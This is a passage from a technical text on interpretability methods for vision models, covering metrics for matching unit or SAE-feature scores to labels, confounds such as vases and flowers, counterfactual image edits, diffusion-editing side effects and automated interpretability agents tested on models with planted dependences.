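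Five of the 18 metrics fell for more than 90% of units in every test: correlation, AUPRC, IoU, cosine similarity and the F1 score. F1 is 2B/(H + P), and it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, which is a serious weakness. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every score of a set of units for bird properties, the ranking result for cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, even though the order of the images hadn't changed.

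Most of the failures come from rare properties. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images contain a property and the unit scores 1 on exactly those images and 0 on the others. If someone adds 10 false labels, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. Accuracy, the share of images where score and label agree, only drops from 100% to 99.9%, because score and label still agree on the 9,980 images that have neither a label nor a high score. Several studies instead use the difference between the average score of images with the label and the average score of those without it, which also changes little. If 5 of the 10 correct labels are missing, this difference only drops from 1 to 0.9995, because those 5 images barely raise the average of the 9,995 unlabelled images. For properties present in more than a tenth of the images, nearly all the metrics worked. But SAE features are meant to be active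 rarely, so researchers need a metric that also works for rare properties.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real broader and narrower categories, since random labels might not resemble real mistakes closely. The same five metrics passed. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. The ranking results are based on class scores and may not hold for units in the middle of a network.

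Neither test simulates a confound. "Flowers" is not a broader or narrower version of "vase", since either can appear in a picture without the other. A metric can therefore pass both tests and still give a high value to a confound.

### Which images to label, and how well

Labelling thousands of images for every explanation is expensive, so many researchers label a small sample, taking half from the top of the ranking and half at random. The last row of the table shows how this affects correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. If a property occurs in 1% of images, there is a 78% chance that none of the 25 random ones has it. Such a sample will rarely include an image that has the property but scores low, so it will usually fail to show that an explanation is too broad.

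Researchers can oversample informative images if they weight each sampled image by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a random draw and q is its actual chance. An image made 50 times as likely to be selected then counts for one fiftieth as much. In the crowd-sourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess labels in advance, and favoured the images likely to contribute most to the correlation. They needed about one thirtieth as many labels as with a random draw to reach the same error.

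Labels also contain mistakes. The crowd workers in that study were wrong about 13% of the time, even on simple properties such as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 images had a property, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark 87 images and wrongly mark 1,287, so only 6% of the marked images would have it. If two independent workers both marked an image, the chance that it had the property would still be only 31% by Bayes' rule. With three workers, it would be 75%. These calculations start from the same 1% probability for every image. Oikarinen and colleagues got better results by starting from SigLIP's estimate for each image instead.

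They then tested descriptions from five methods on 100 randomly chosen units in each of two classifiers. The average correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, the highest of which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in a unit's scores. Mistakes in the labels probably lowered these figures, but short descriptions still seem to leave out most of what a typical unit does. Only the best method fits its descriptions to the whole range of scores instead of just the top.

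### Vases and flowers in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 1,000 photographs with labels for vases and flowers, and counts how many score above the vase unit's threshold.

| Photographs | Number | High scores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase and flowers | 180 | 162 | 90% |
| Vase only | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Flowers only | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Neither | 750 | 0 | 0% |

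The vase explanation looks strong when it is the only one tested. High scores occur in 164 of the 200 photographs with a vase (82%) and 45 of the 800 without one (5.6%). The correlation between containing a vase and scoring high is 0.75, far above the averages for real units.

However, "flowers" fits the high scores better than "vase" does. There are 209 high scores, so the IoU for "vase" is 164/(209 + 200 − 164) = 0.67, and for "flowers" it is 207/(209 + 230 − 207) = 0.89. The correlation for "flowers" is 0.93. Combining the two labels doesn't help, since "vase or flowers" has an IoU of 0.84 and "vase and flowers" only 0.71.

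A higher IoU shows which label fits better overall, but not whether a vase makes a high score more likely when flowers are already present. To test this, the researcher compares photographs that differ in one label and agree on the other. Among photographs with flowers, 90% score high whether or not there is a vase. Among photographs with a vase, 90% score high with flowers and 10% without. Flowers therefore account for nearly all of the difference, and the vase looked important because 180 of the 200 vases had flowers.

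Only 70 of the 1,000 photographs distinguish the two explanations, because they show a vase without flowers or flowers without a vase. The other 930 show both or neither, so "vase" and "flowers" would each have an IoU of 0.90 on those photographs alone.

Because the two decisive groups are small, their percentages are uncertain. For 2 out of 20, the simplest formula for a 95% interval gives −3% to 23%, and a negative share is impossible. The Wilson interval is better suited to small samples:

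(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For the 2 high scores out of 20 empty vases (p = 0.1, n = 20, z = 1.96), the 95% interval runs from 3% to 30%. For the 45 out of 50, it runs from 79% to 96%. The intervals are far apart, so flowers clearly matter, but an empty vase might raise the score in almost a third of cases or hardly ever. With 20 high scores out of 200 empty vases, the interval would shrink to between 7% and 15%. These intervals assume that the photographs are independent. Twenty shots of the same vase from one shop's catalogue would provide much less evidence than twenty independent photographs.

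The two empty vases that scored high deserve a closer look. None of the 750 photographs with neither a vase nor flowers scored high. If vases made no difference when there were no flowers, the chance that both high scores would fall among the 20 empty vases would be about 1 in 1,600. Vases may have a small effect of their own, or these two may have flowers painted on them or hold a few dried stalks that the rater overlooked.

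Labelling mistakes distort small groups the most. Suppose the vase labels are perfect, but a single worker labels the flowers and is wrong 13% of the time. About 23 of the 180 photographs with both properties would end up in the "vase only" group, which would lose about 3 of its own 20. Most of the added photographs score high, so the share of high scores among supposedly empty vases would jump from 10% to about 56%, and the vase explanation would seem largely right after all. Rechecking the 40 or so photographs in that group takes only a few minutes.

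Even careful labels cover only the properties somebody thought of. If most flowers are red, the unit may be responding to red, and a table with columns only for vases and flowers can't show whether it is. The researcher can add a label for red and split every group again, but each new label doubles the number of groups. Ten labels give 1,024 groups, more than there are photographs, and many of the combinations that matter would be empty.

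### Matching SAE features to annotations

SAE features complicate the test further, because one property may be spread over several features. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe features whose activation has holes inside the object they should cover, with other features filling the gaps. They trace this partly to the training objective, which treats every patch separately. Shuffling the patches of all the images would leave the objective unchanged, so it does not favour a feature that covers a whole vase over one that covers scattered pieces. Adding a term that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings with synthetic data.

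If three features each cover a third of the vases, each will have a low IoU for "vase" even though together they fit it well. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches each label to a small set of features. It counts a feature as active on an image if its score is above zero, and a set as active if any of its features is. The procedure first picks the feature that best fits the label. It then removes the images that feature covers, picks the feature that best fits the rest, and repeats until the F1 score stops improving or the set reaches its maximum size, normally three.

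Suppose that, of a set of images, only images 1 to 6 show striped birds. Feature A is active on images 1 to 4, feature B on images 1 to 4 and 7, and feature C on images 5 and 6. A and B have the highest individual F1 scores, 0.80 and 0.73, but together they score only 0.73 because B adds only image 7, which doesn't show a striped bird. The procedure chooses A first, removes images 1 to 4, and then chooses C. Together, A and C cover all six striped-bird images and no others.

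When choosing features, Klotz and colleagues favour precision, which they define as the share of a feature's active images that have the property. Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure recall. A feature that covers only part of a property is acceptable because other features can cover the rest, but one that is often active on the wrong images would spoil the whole set.

Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on whole-image vectors from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. The labels came from a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. Sets of features matched the labels better than single features did. But larger SAEs produce more matches by chance, even without training, because they have more features to choose from, so the researchers subtracted the result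 of an untrained SAE of the same size. All the SAEs scored well below simple classifiers trained directly on the image models' vectors, so the vectors contain a good deal of information about the labelled properties that no small set of features captures.

Because a good match may still reflect a confound, they also checked how the matched features responded to edited images. They used an image editor to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes in which one kind of object is present or removed. Their measure, the TAPAScore, is

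TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem,

where Δadd is the average change in the features matched to the added property and Δrem is the average change in those matched to the removed one. For example, suppose an edit turns solid breasts into spotted ones in 100 pairs. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 30 pairs and off in 5, Δadd is 0.25. If the features for "solid" switch off in 20 pairs and on in 2, Δrem is −0.18, and the TAPAScore is 0.43. Features that follow the background would score about zero, since the edit is meant to leave the background alone. For the COCO scenes, where nothing is added, Δadd is zero.

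The matching score and the TAPAScore both fell clearly for untrained SAEs and random activations, with the TAPAScore close to zero. Some established metrics failed this check. One that measures how similar a feature's most activating images are to each other barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and one that measures how well an SAE preserves similarities between images gave higher scores to untrained SAEs.

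The two scores did not always agree. For one type of SAE trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird pictures, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, the two scores were positively correlated for birds. For the COCO scenes, the correlation was close to zero when sets of features were matched and negative for single features. These figures compare whole SAEs, not individual features, but they suggest that how well an SAE fits the labels is a poor predictor of what happens when an object disappears from a crowded scene.

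The feature that best matched "sports ball" resembles the vase and flowers example. Its four top images were all of tennis, and one had no visible ball. If the feature responds to tennis scenes in general, removing the ball from a picture should leave it active.

The annotations also had problems. Three of the top four images for "orange upperparts" lacked that label because the orange was on the bird's underside. For "purple underparts", which are very rare, none of the top four images was right. Such mismatches lower the matching score and can come from either the annotation or the feature.

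The edited pictures were imperfect too. People checked every COCO pair before it entered the final set, and rejected 36% of those that had passed an automatic check. They checked only some of the bird pairs, and a blind review suggests that about 10% of the unchecked ones are faulty. Features matched to properties that the edit should not have touched still switched on or off in 12% of cases for COCO and 21% for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is a noticeable amount of unintended change. Some of it may come from faulty edits, and some from features that several attributes share.

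### Predicting patch scores from a description

Annotated collections can only test properties that someone has annotated. Chiaburu and colleagues avoid this limit by having a language model predict a feature's scores from a description. They divide each image into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model describes each patch. The language model receives the captions and scores for five of the feature's top ten images and writes one sentence about what the feature responds to. It then uses that sentence and the captions for ten new images to predict a score from 0 to 10 for every patch, without access to the true scores. The method reports the correlation between the predicted and true scores.

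Predictions for one feature, described as "green vegetation", had a correlation of 0.76 with the true scores. They followed the pattern of the true scores but not their size. For example, the model predicted 9 for some patches of grass that scored 5. Average correlations across the 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset were much lower, between 0.02 and 0.43.

To check that the captions mattered, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them among the patches. The average correlation fell from 0.3539 to −0.0136, so the model's success depended on having the right caption for each patch. The drop doesn't show that the descriptions were correct, because if flowers and vases appear in the same patches, the description "vase" will predict a flower feature's scores quite well. Swapping the descriptions between features would test them more directly.

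Five of the ten new images come from the top of the ranking, and five are chosen at random. This kind of sample lets overly broad descriptions pass. Scoring patches instead of whole images reduces the problem, because a top image also contains patches with low scores. But the sample will still include few images that fit the description and have low scores in every patch.

Chiaburu and colleagues also computed six common metrics for the same SAEs and found that they agreed little with each other or with the prediction score. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to what theory suggests. The combination with the worst reconstruction had the second-best prediction score, 0.42. The combination with the best monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a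 feature are, had a prediction score of 0.16, while the combination with the worst monosemanticity score had 0.32.

The formula for the monosemanticity score may explain some of this. It adds up the similarity of every pair of images, weighted by how active the feature is on both, and divides by the total number of pairs. A feature that is fully active on 10 identical pictures out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest would score 90/999,000, or about 0.0001, even though it is extremely consistent. The metric therefore gives rare features lower scores, and the SAEs with the fewest active features did have the lowest values. So when two metrics disagree about a feature, one of them may only be measuring how often the feature is active.

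The prediction score has some support from the small survey in which people named two features and then predicted their scores. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. On the 14 test images where the feature was active, the language model and the participants tended to do well on the same images. The correlation was 0.62, but with so few images, the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The model also predicted both features better than the average participant, with correlations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water. However, the survey compares performance on individual images, and both features were easy to name, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a low prediction score would also be hard for people to understand.

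## Changing and generating images to test a cause

Only 70 of the 1,000 labelled photographs in the vase example could be used to distinguish "vase" from "flowers". A researcher can remove the flowers from a photograph of flowers in a vase and compute the score again, instead of searching for more photographs that separate the two. The edited picture is a counterfactual image, in which one property changes and the rest stays as close to the same as possible. Keeping the rest the same is most of the difficulty, but if it is the same, the flowers account for the change in score, no matter how often flowers and vases occur together in ordinary photographs.

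### Matched pairs and placebo edits

Suppose a researcher has n photographs with flowers. Let xᵢ be one of them and xᵢ′ the same photograph without the flowers. The average effect of the flowers is

E = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)).

Photographs differ in many other ways that affect the score, and comparing each one with its own edited version cancels most of those differences.

Editing itself can also change the score, because editing tools blur textures and shift colours. A photograph chosen for its very high score is also likely to lose some of it after almost any change, since many details had to suit the unit at once. The researcher therefore needs a placebo edit, which uses the same tool on the same area but leaves the property in place. For example, the tool could replace the flowers with other flowers. If xᵢ″ is the placebo version, the effect of the flowers beyond that of editing is

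E* = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ″) − f(xᵢ′)).

Here are invented scores for five photographs:

| Photograph | Original | Other flowers (placebo) | No flowers | Placebo minus no flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

Removing the flowers lowers the score by 6.6 on average, and the placebo lowers it by 1.0, so the flowers account for 5.6 of the drop. The usual 95% interval for the mean of the five paired differences is 4.2 to 7.0. A sign test is cruder but needs fewer assumptions. If removal and placebo had the same effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, and the probability that all five would be positive, as they are here, would be 1 in 32.

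The researcher would then remove the vase and leave the flowers on the table. Removing the flowers shows whether the score depends on them in pictures that already score high. It also helps to add flowers to pictures that have none, to see whether flowers are enough to raise the score in other scenes. If a unit scores high only when a picture has both flowers and an indoor table, its score would drop when the flowers are removed, but would not rise when flowers are added to a picture of a beach.

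*Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how an image classifier's reliance on a visual cue develops from layer to layer, uses a placebo of this kind and calls it a sham edit. It also repeats the procedure on neighbouring and randomly chosen areas. When a picture has no room for a control area of the right size, the study drops the picture from the comparison, because a smaller area would understate the control's effect.

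### Ways to make the change

Every way of editing a photograph can disturb something besides the target.

| Method | What else may change | A possible placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Masking: cover the flowers with a plain patch | The patch has hard edges and hides whatever is behind it | Cover an equal area of wall |
| Inpainting: let a model fill in the area | The model may draw a new object, or leave the old shadow | Fill in the area with other flowers |
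| Compositing: paste the vase onto another background | Lighting, scale, outline and shadows may not fit | Paste it onto a similar background |
| Text-guided editing: ask for a picture without flowers | Anything in the picture may change | Ask for another kind of flower |

Compositing is particularly useful for separating the effect of an object from that of its surroundings, since the same vase can be placed on a table, a beach or a road. Text-guided editing is the most flexible method and the hardest to control. It usually relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the noise added to an image. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text description. To edit a photograph, researchers commonly run these steps in reverse to find noise that would produce the photograph, then run them forwards with a different description.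 This regenerates the whole picture, so the background may change too.

In *FiRe* (2026), one version of an edit to make a face smile produced a strong smile but also changed much of the face and the background. Restricting the edit to a mask around the mouth helped, but the changes inside the mask could still be too strong, so the method also adjusts their strength and stops early. Edits to chest X-rays can satisfy the instruction but also alter a second medical finding or move a support device, according to *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026). An editor can also fail in the opposite way, by copying the source almost perfectly and never making the requested change. An experiment therefore has to check both that the target changed and that the rest of the image did not.

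### Guiding an image by the unit's own score

The edits so far require choosing a property to test beforehand. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) instead use the unit's score to guide the diffusion model, and then look at what changed. Their method adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the text description at every step to make the finished picture score as high, or as low, as possible. The diffusion model keeps the result close to a natural photograph, which earlier image synthesis methods often failed to do.

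To study the role of the background, they start from a real photograph x̂ and penalise changes to the main object. Leaving out a similar penalty on the model's compressed version of the picture, they maximise

f(x) − w‖S ⊙ (x − x̂)‖²,

where S is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and w sets the strength of the penalty. To lower the score, they reverse the sign of f. The background is free to change, while the object should stay nearly the same.

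They applied this to two neurons in ResNet-50 that earlier work had labelled as responding to something other than the class object. The table gives the neuron's score in each picture, with the classifier's confidence in the correct class in brackets.

| Photograph | Neuron lowered | Original | Neuron raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, first | 0.02 (0.04) | 2.24 (0.93) | 5.74 (0.99) |
| Fiddler crab, second | 0.17 (0.16) | 1.31 (0.86) | 3.10 (0.95) |
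| Prairie chicken, first | 0.08 (0.01) | 3.23 (0.87) | 5.88 (0.97) |
| Prairie chicken, second | 0.32 (0.00) | 3.28 (0.57) | 6.78 (0.80) |

Raising the "fiddler crab" neuron made the background sandier. Lowering it removed the sand but left the crab, and confidence in "fiddler crab" for the first picture fell from 0.93 to 0.04. For the prairie chicken, the corresponding property was dry grass. An older method that changes pixels directly pushed the crab neuron much higher, to 9.76, but it produced mostly artificial patterns, and confidence in "fiddler crab" fell to zero.

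The method was designed to raise the neuron's score, so any evidence that sand affects the score must come from how the picture changed, not from the rise itself. A viewer still has to interpret that change. Removing the sand may also have changed the background's colour or brightness, and either could affect the score. A more direct test would have an editor without access to the score replace the sand with, say, gravel of the same colour.

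The crab pictures also can't show whether sand is enough without a crab. Augustin and colleagues tested whether a feature is enough without the object for other classes. They changed a photograph of a grey whale to raise a weighted combination of neurons linked to the class "fireboat", and the confidence in "fireboat" rose from 0.00 to 0.97. When they changed a photograph of a fireboat to raise a combination linked to "great white shark", the water surface changed and the confidence in "great white shark" rose from 0.02 to 0.29, although no shark appeared.

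They also checked some of their discoveries on real photographs. A search for images on which two classifiers disagreed suggested that a version of CLIP labels any spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon", and two real photographs of that scene got confidences of 0.94 and 0.99. A generated image can also exaggerate a real mistake. For the label "space bar", which means the keyboard key, generated images of a bar in outer space got confidences of 1.00 and 0.99, while similar real images got only 0.81 and 0.40.

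### Describing monkey neurons and testing the descriptions

Researchers can also generate new images from a written description. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* for neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain: V1, which responds to simple patterns such as edges, and V4, which responds to more complex shapes and textures. They used digital twins, which are models trained to predict each neuron's recorded responses, and kept only the neurons that the models predicted well. This left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%).

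For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through a model that predicts the neuron's responses, and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro had described each picture in enough detail for someone to recreate it. It used the descriptions of the 15 highest-ranked photographs to write a hypothesis about what excites the neuron, and those of the 15 lowest to write one about what suppresses it. The researchers instructed it to use concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy, dark spherical form" instead of "an eye", and to say which properties could vary without affecting the response.

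The hypotheses were then tested on newly generated images. Gemini turned each hypothesis into several prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 generated images from them. Because exact positions and angles are hard to specify in words, a program also rotated, scaled and moved each image to find the strongest predicted response. The table shows how many neurons had at least one generated image with a response beyond each percentile of their responses to natural photographs. The control applied the same spatial search to random photographs.

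| Target | From the hypothesis | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, above the 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, above the 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, below the 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, below the 1st | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, above the 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, above the 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, below the 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |
| V1, below the 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The figures for low responses cover only the 166 neurons in V4 and 343 in V1 that are active enough at rest for suppression to be meaningful. In V1, the descriptions worked much less well for suppression than for excitation. Lad and colleagues suggest that many different patterns may suppress a V1 neuron, so one description misses most of them, or that words are too coarse to specify exact angles and spacings.

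The control may have been too easy to beat. The best of ten random photographs would pass the 95th percentile about 40% of the time even without a spatial search, so the control's 8.8% suggests that it was allowed fewer attempts than the generated images. This difference could exaggerate the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because the best of ten random photographs would pass the 99th percentile only about 10% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the descriptions in V4.

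No monkey saw any of the generated pictures. Every percentage in the table is based on predictions from models of neurons, and a picture could produce the intended prediction because of a mistake in the model. Lad and colleagues add that the photographs came from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of the caption writer, the image generator and the network inside the V4 models. Features common in ImageNet are therefore easy to describe, draw and model, which could inflate the success rate. They call animal experiments the essential next step.

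The design also does little to separate properties that occur together. One V4 neuron's description mentions eye-like shapes surrounded by skin-like textures, and the generated pictures contain both. Their high scores show that the combination is enough to excite the model, but the texture might contribute nothing. Testing this would require pictures of the same shape on metal or cloth. Likewise, a description of the vase unit based on pictures of flowers in vases would pass even if the vase had no effect on the score.

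### Editing pictures to study a brain voxel

*Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex* (Grosbard, Geva and Yovel, 2026) comes closer to changing one property at a time. It uses the patch vectors of LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, to predict the responses of 83,071 voxels in four people. A voxel is a volume of brain tissue, about a cubic millimetre in size, whose activity a scanner records. The predictions explain about 30% of the variation in a voxel's response on average.

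One method uses integrated gradients to find the 50 patch vectors that contribute most to the predicted response of one voxel to one picture. It matches each vector to the ten words it most resembles, and a language model condenses the resulting 500 words into a short description. An image editor then removes the described feature from pictures with a high response or adds it to pictures with a low one. Removing the feature significantly lowered the predicted response, and adding it significantly raised the response.

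To measure the size of the shift, they compare it with the gap between a picture x that the voxel prefers and a picture x′ that it does not. If h is the predicted response and x′ + f is the second picture with the feature added,

faithfulness = (h(x′ + f) − h(x′)) / (h(x) − h(x′)).

If the two pictures have predicted responses of 10 and 2, and adding the feature raises the lower response to 6, the faithfulness is 4/8 = 0.5. As a control, the team added features described from randomly chosen patches of the preferred picture. These edits were significantly less faithful. This control is stronger than a comparison with the unedited picture because it accounts for the effect of adding any feature at all.

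Grosbard and colleagues then combined the picture-by-picture descriptions into one profile per voxel, and found that editing with the profile raised the predicted response even more. Part of this gain could come from selection. They built each profile from the most successful quarter or so of the earlier edits and tested it on the same low-response pictures, though new pictures would have made a fairer test.

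Some of the profiles may also reflect confounds in the photographs. In a brain area known to prefer bodies, the shared profile includes people surfing and skiing. Adding a surfer to a picture adds a body, a board and probably some water, so a rise in the response could come from any of them. Grosbard and colleagues also accept that, although their edits show what causes a change in the model's prediction, the link to the brain remains a correlation until someone scans people looking at the edited pictures.

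### Confounds that the editor adds

An image-editing model learns from photographs in which properties occur together, so its edits can bring back the confounds the experiment is meant to remove. Some unwanted changes come from how diffusion models follow instructions.

Most text-guided editors exaggerate the influence of the description to make the requested change visible. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the description c and once without it, written ∅, and extends the difference:

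ε̂ = ε(∅) + ω(ε(c) − ε(∅)).

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary prediction from the description, and larger values strengthen the description's influence. But the description covers the whole picture, including what should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single ω therefore strengthens every attribute in the description, an effect called attribute amplification. Asking for a smile with strong guidance also made a person look older, added glasses and altered the person's identity. In mammograms, changing the breast density made more of the circular skin markers appear. A unit that responds to those markers would then seem to respond to dense tissue.

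Their remedy divides the description into groups, each with its own weight:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + Σₘ ωₘ(ε(cₘ) − ε(∅)).

Here cₘ contains only the attributes in group m. Suppose that, at one step, the description adds a push of 2 towards a smile and a push of 1 towards an already masculine appearance. A single weight of 3 turns these into 6 and 3, while separate weights of 3 for the smile and 1 for everything else turn them into 6 and 1.

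Xia and colleagues used separately trained classifiers to measure side effects as the change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with an edit at ω = 1. If the AUROC for sex rises after a smile edit, the edit has made the sexes easier to tell apart. On photographs of faces, a competing method called SA-DCG raised the AUROC for smiling by 12.9 points and for sex by 3.0. The factored method raised the AUROC for smiling by 13.1 points and lowered it for sex by 1.5. In chest X-rays edited to change the patient's sex, ordinary guidance shifted other attributes by 10.7 points and the factored method by 0.6.

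The remedy requires a model trained on separately labelled attributes, and someone has to decide beforehand which attributes should stay the same. The measurements also cover only attributes for which there is a classifier. If an edit changes the wallpaper and there is no classifier for wallpaper, the measurements won't show that change.

Some properties change together because one causes the other, which makes it less obvious what "keeping the rest the same" means. If an edit makes a person in a photograph forty years older, the hair should probably thin too. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) handles such cases with a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which others. It predicts each attribute from its causes, so a change in age can carry over to baldness, and passes the updated values to a diffusion model.

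One of its tests uses drawings of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. Moving the light should move the shadow but not the pendulum. The table gives the average errors in drawings edited by changing the light.

| Attribute | No graph | Wrong graph | Correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Light position | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Shadow length | 0.235 | 0.104 | 0.051 |
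| Shadow position | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Without a causal graph, the editor sometimes moved the pendulum along with the light, because it had learned only that the two attributes were correlated. Even a partly wrong graph removed most of that error.

For faces, a basic version of the method gave women masculine features when asked to add a beard. The full version, which gives each attribute its own vector in the description and trains these vectors to stay apart, produced a woman with a beard. An optional step that confines edits to the relevant area made the pictures more realistic and changed less of the rest of the image, but it also weakened the edits. The F1 score for whether the requested change was visible fell from 52.1 to 48.2 for beards and from 58.8 to 51.4 for baldness.

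The picture of the bearded woman is usually more useful for tracing an unexpected high score, because a unit that responds to beards should score it differently from one that responds to male faces. But it looks unlike most training photographs, so a high score might come from the unusual combination of features. An edit that also changes whatever the first change would affect looks more natural, but it doesn't show which of those changes the unit responds to.

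### When real images are few and synthetic ones plentiful

The most trustworthy image pairs are photographs of the same scene with and without the suspected cause. For example, a researcher can photograph a vase with flowers, then take the flowers out and photograph it again. This is slow, whereas someone editing images can make hundreds of pairs in an afternoon. Photographed pairs alone may provide too little evidence, but a researcher who treats edited pairs as equally reliable may become confident in a wrong answer.

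Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, propose a rule that limits the damage. Let α be the acceptable rate of false positives and ε a small additional risk. The rule declares an effect if

the real data pass the test at level α, or

the real and synthetic data together pass at level α, and the real data alone pass at level α + ε.

Data that pass at the stricter level α also pass at α + ε, so the method reports an effect only if the real data pass at α + ε. The false positive rate therefore cannot exceed α + ε, however misleading the synthetic images are.

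Suppose α = 5% and ε = 2%, and a researcher photographs four arrangements with and without flowers. The score is higher with flowers in all four. If flowers made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 16 times, or 6.25%, which fails at 5% but passes at 7%. If adding 200 edited pairs makes the combined data pass at 5%, the rule declares an effect. If the score had been higher with flowers in only three of the four real pairs, the probability of a result at least this strong by chance would be 31%, and no number of edited pairs could have led the rule to declare an effect.

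Bashari and colleagues tried the rule on part of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder. Each attention layer in the encoder has several heads, which compute separate attention weights, and earlier work had reported that head 6 in layer 22 responds to animals. To score an image, they compared each patch's contribution through this head with CLIP's vector for the text "a photo of an animal", and averaged the absolute values over the patches. They tested whether animal pictures score higher than others, using a small number of ImageNet photographs and 100 images from the generator FLUX.1, with α = 10% and ε = 5%. With fewer than about 45 real photographs, the combined rule detected the difference more often than real photographs alone. At about 45, both detected it nearly every time.

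They also compared two groups of pictures that contained no animals, so any difference would be a false positive. The two groups had similar scores in real photographs but noticeably different scores in generated ones. Testing the generated images alone produced a very high rate of false positives, while the combined rule kept the rate below 10%. Looking at the generated images might not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, generated photographs of Siberian huskies looked realistic, but when the team used them to calibrate lists of likely labels that should contain the right answer 95% of the time, the lists contained it only about 60% of the time.

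The rule protects against misleading synthetic images, but not against a poor choice of comparison. All three animal classes in the test were breeds of dog, and the other three classes were lighters, tennis balls and a kind of mushroom. The result is equally consistent with a head that responds to animals, to dogs or to fur. Photographs of fish, snakes and fur coats would help distinguish these explanations.

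## Automated investigators and models with a planted dependence

Nobody has a list of what each unit in an ordinary network responds to, so a wrong explanation can go uncorrected. Researchers therefore also test their methods on models in which they have planted a dependence. If they build a vase classifier that needs flowers in the image, a good method should report flowers rather than "ceramic vases". These tests matter more now that language models can run a whole investigation, from choosing the test images to writing the conclusion, without anyone checking the steps in between.

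Published findings are a less reliable answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to repeat six published analyses of language models. The agent's model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite one of the analyses from memory and guess much of another without running experiments. The published answers were also open to doubt. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but it attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of 150 new examples. A newly built model with a planted dependence avoids both problems, although an agent might still guess without experiments that a vase classifier relies on flowers.

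### How an agent runs an inquiry

*FIND* (2023) tested early automated interpretability agents (AIAs) on functions whose structure was known. An AIA is a language model that chooses inputs, such as the names of countries, looks at the function's outputs and describes what the function does. The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. A later agent, MAIA (2024), applied this approach to images, with tools for generating and editing pictures. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to label SAE features and tells it to conclude after 25 rounds.

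Li and colleagues' agent, SAIA, has similar tools but also checks its own conclusions. It receives a model and a target, such as "vase", and looks for properties that raise or lower the score while a vase is present.

1. The agent fetches the photographs with the highest scores from ImageNet.
2. It lists several hypotheses about what these photographs have in common.
3. It writes short programs that generate new images or edit existing ones, and runs the model on them. For example, it might change the colour of a suit and compare the scores.
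4. It revises the list and runs more experiments until it settles on one conclusion.
5. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right, and ten for images that should score low. All twenty ask for the target object, and an image generator produces them.
6. If the average scores of the two groups are too close together, the agent studies the images that broke the prediction, forms new hypotheses and returns to step 3.

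In one run, the agent concluded that a teddy bear classifier gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. The check showed that the highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, whether or not the setting was educational, so the agent changed its hypothesis. Li and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

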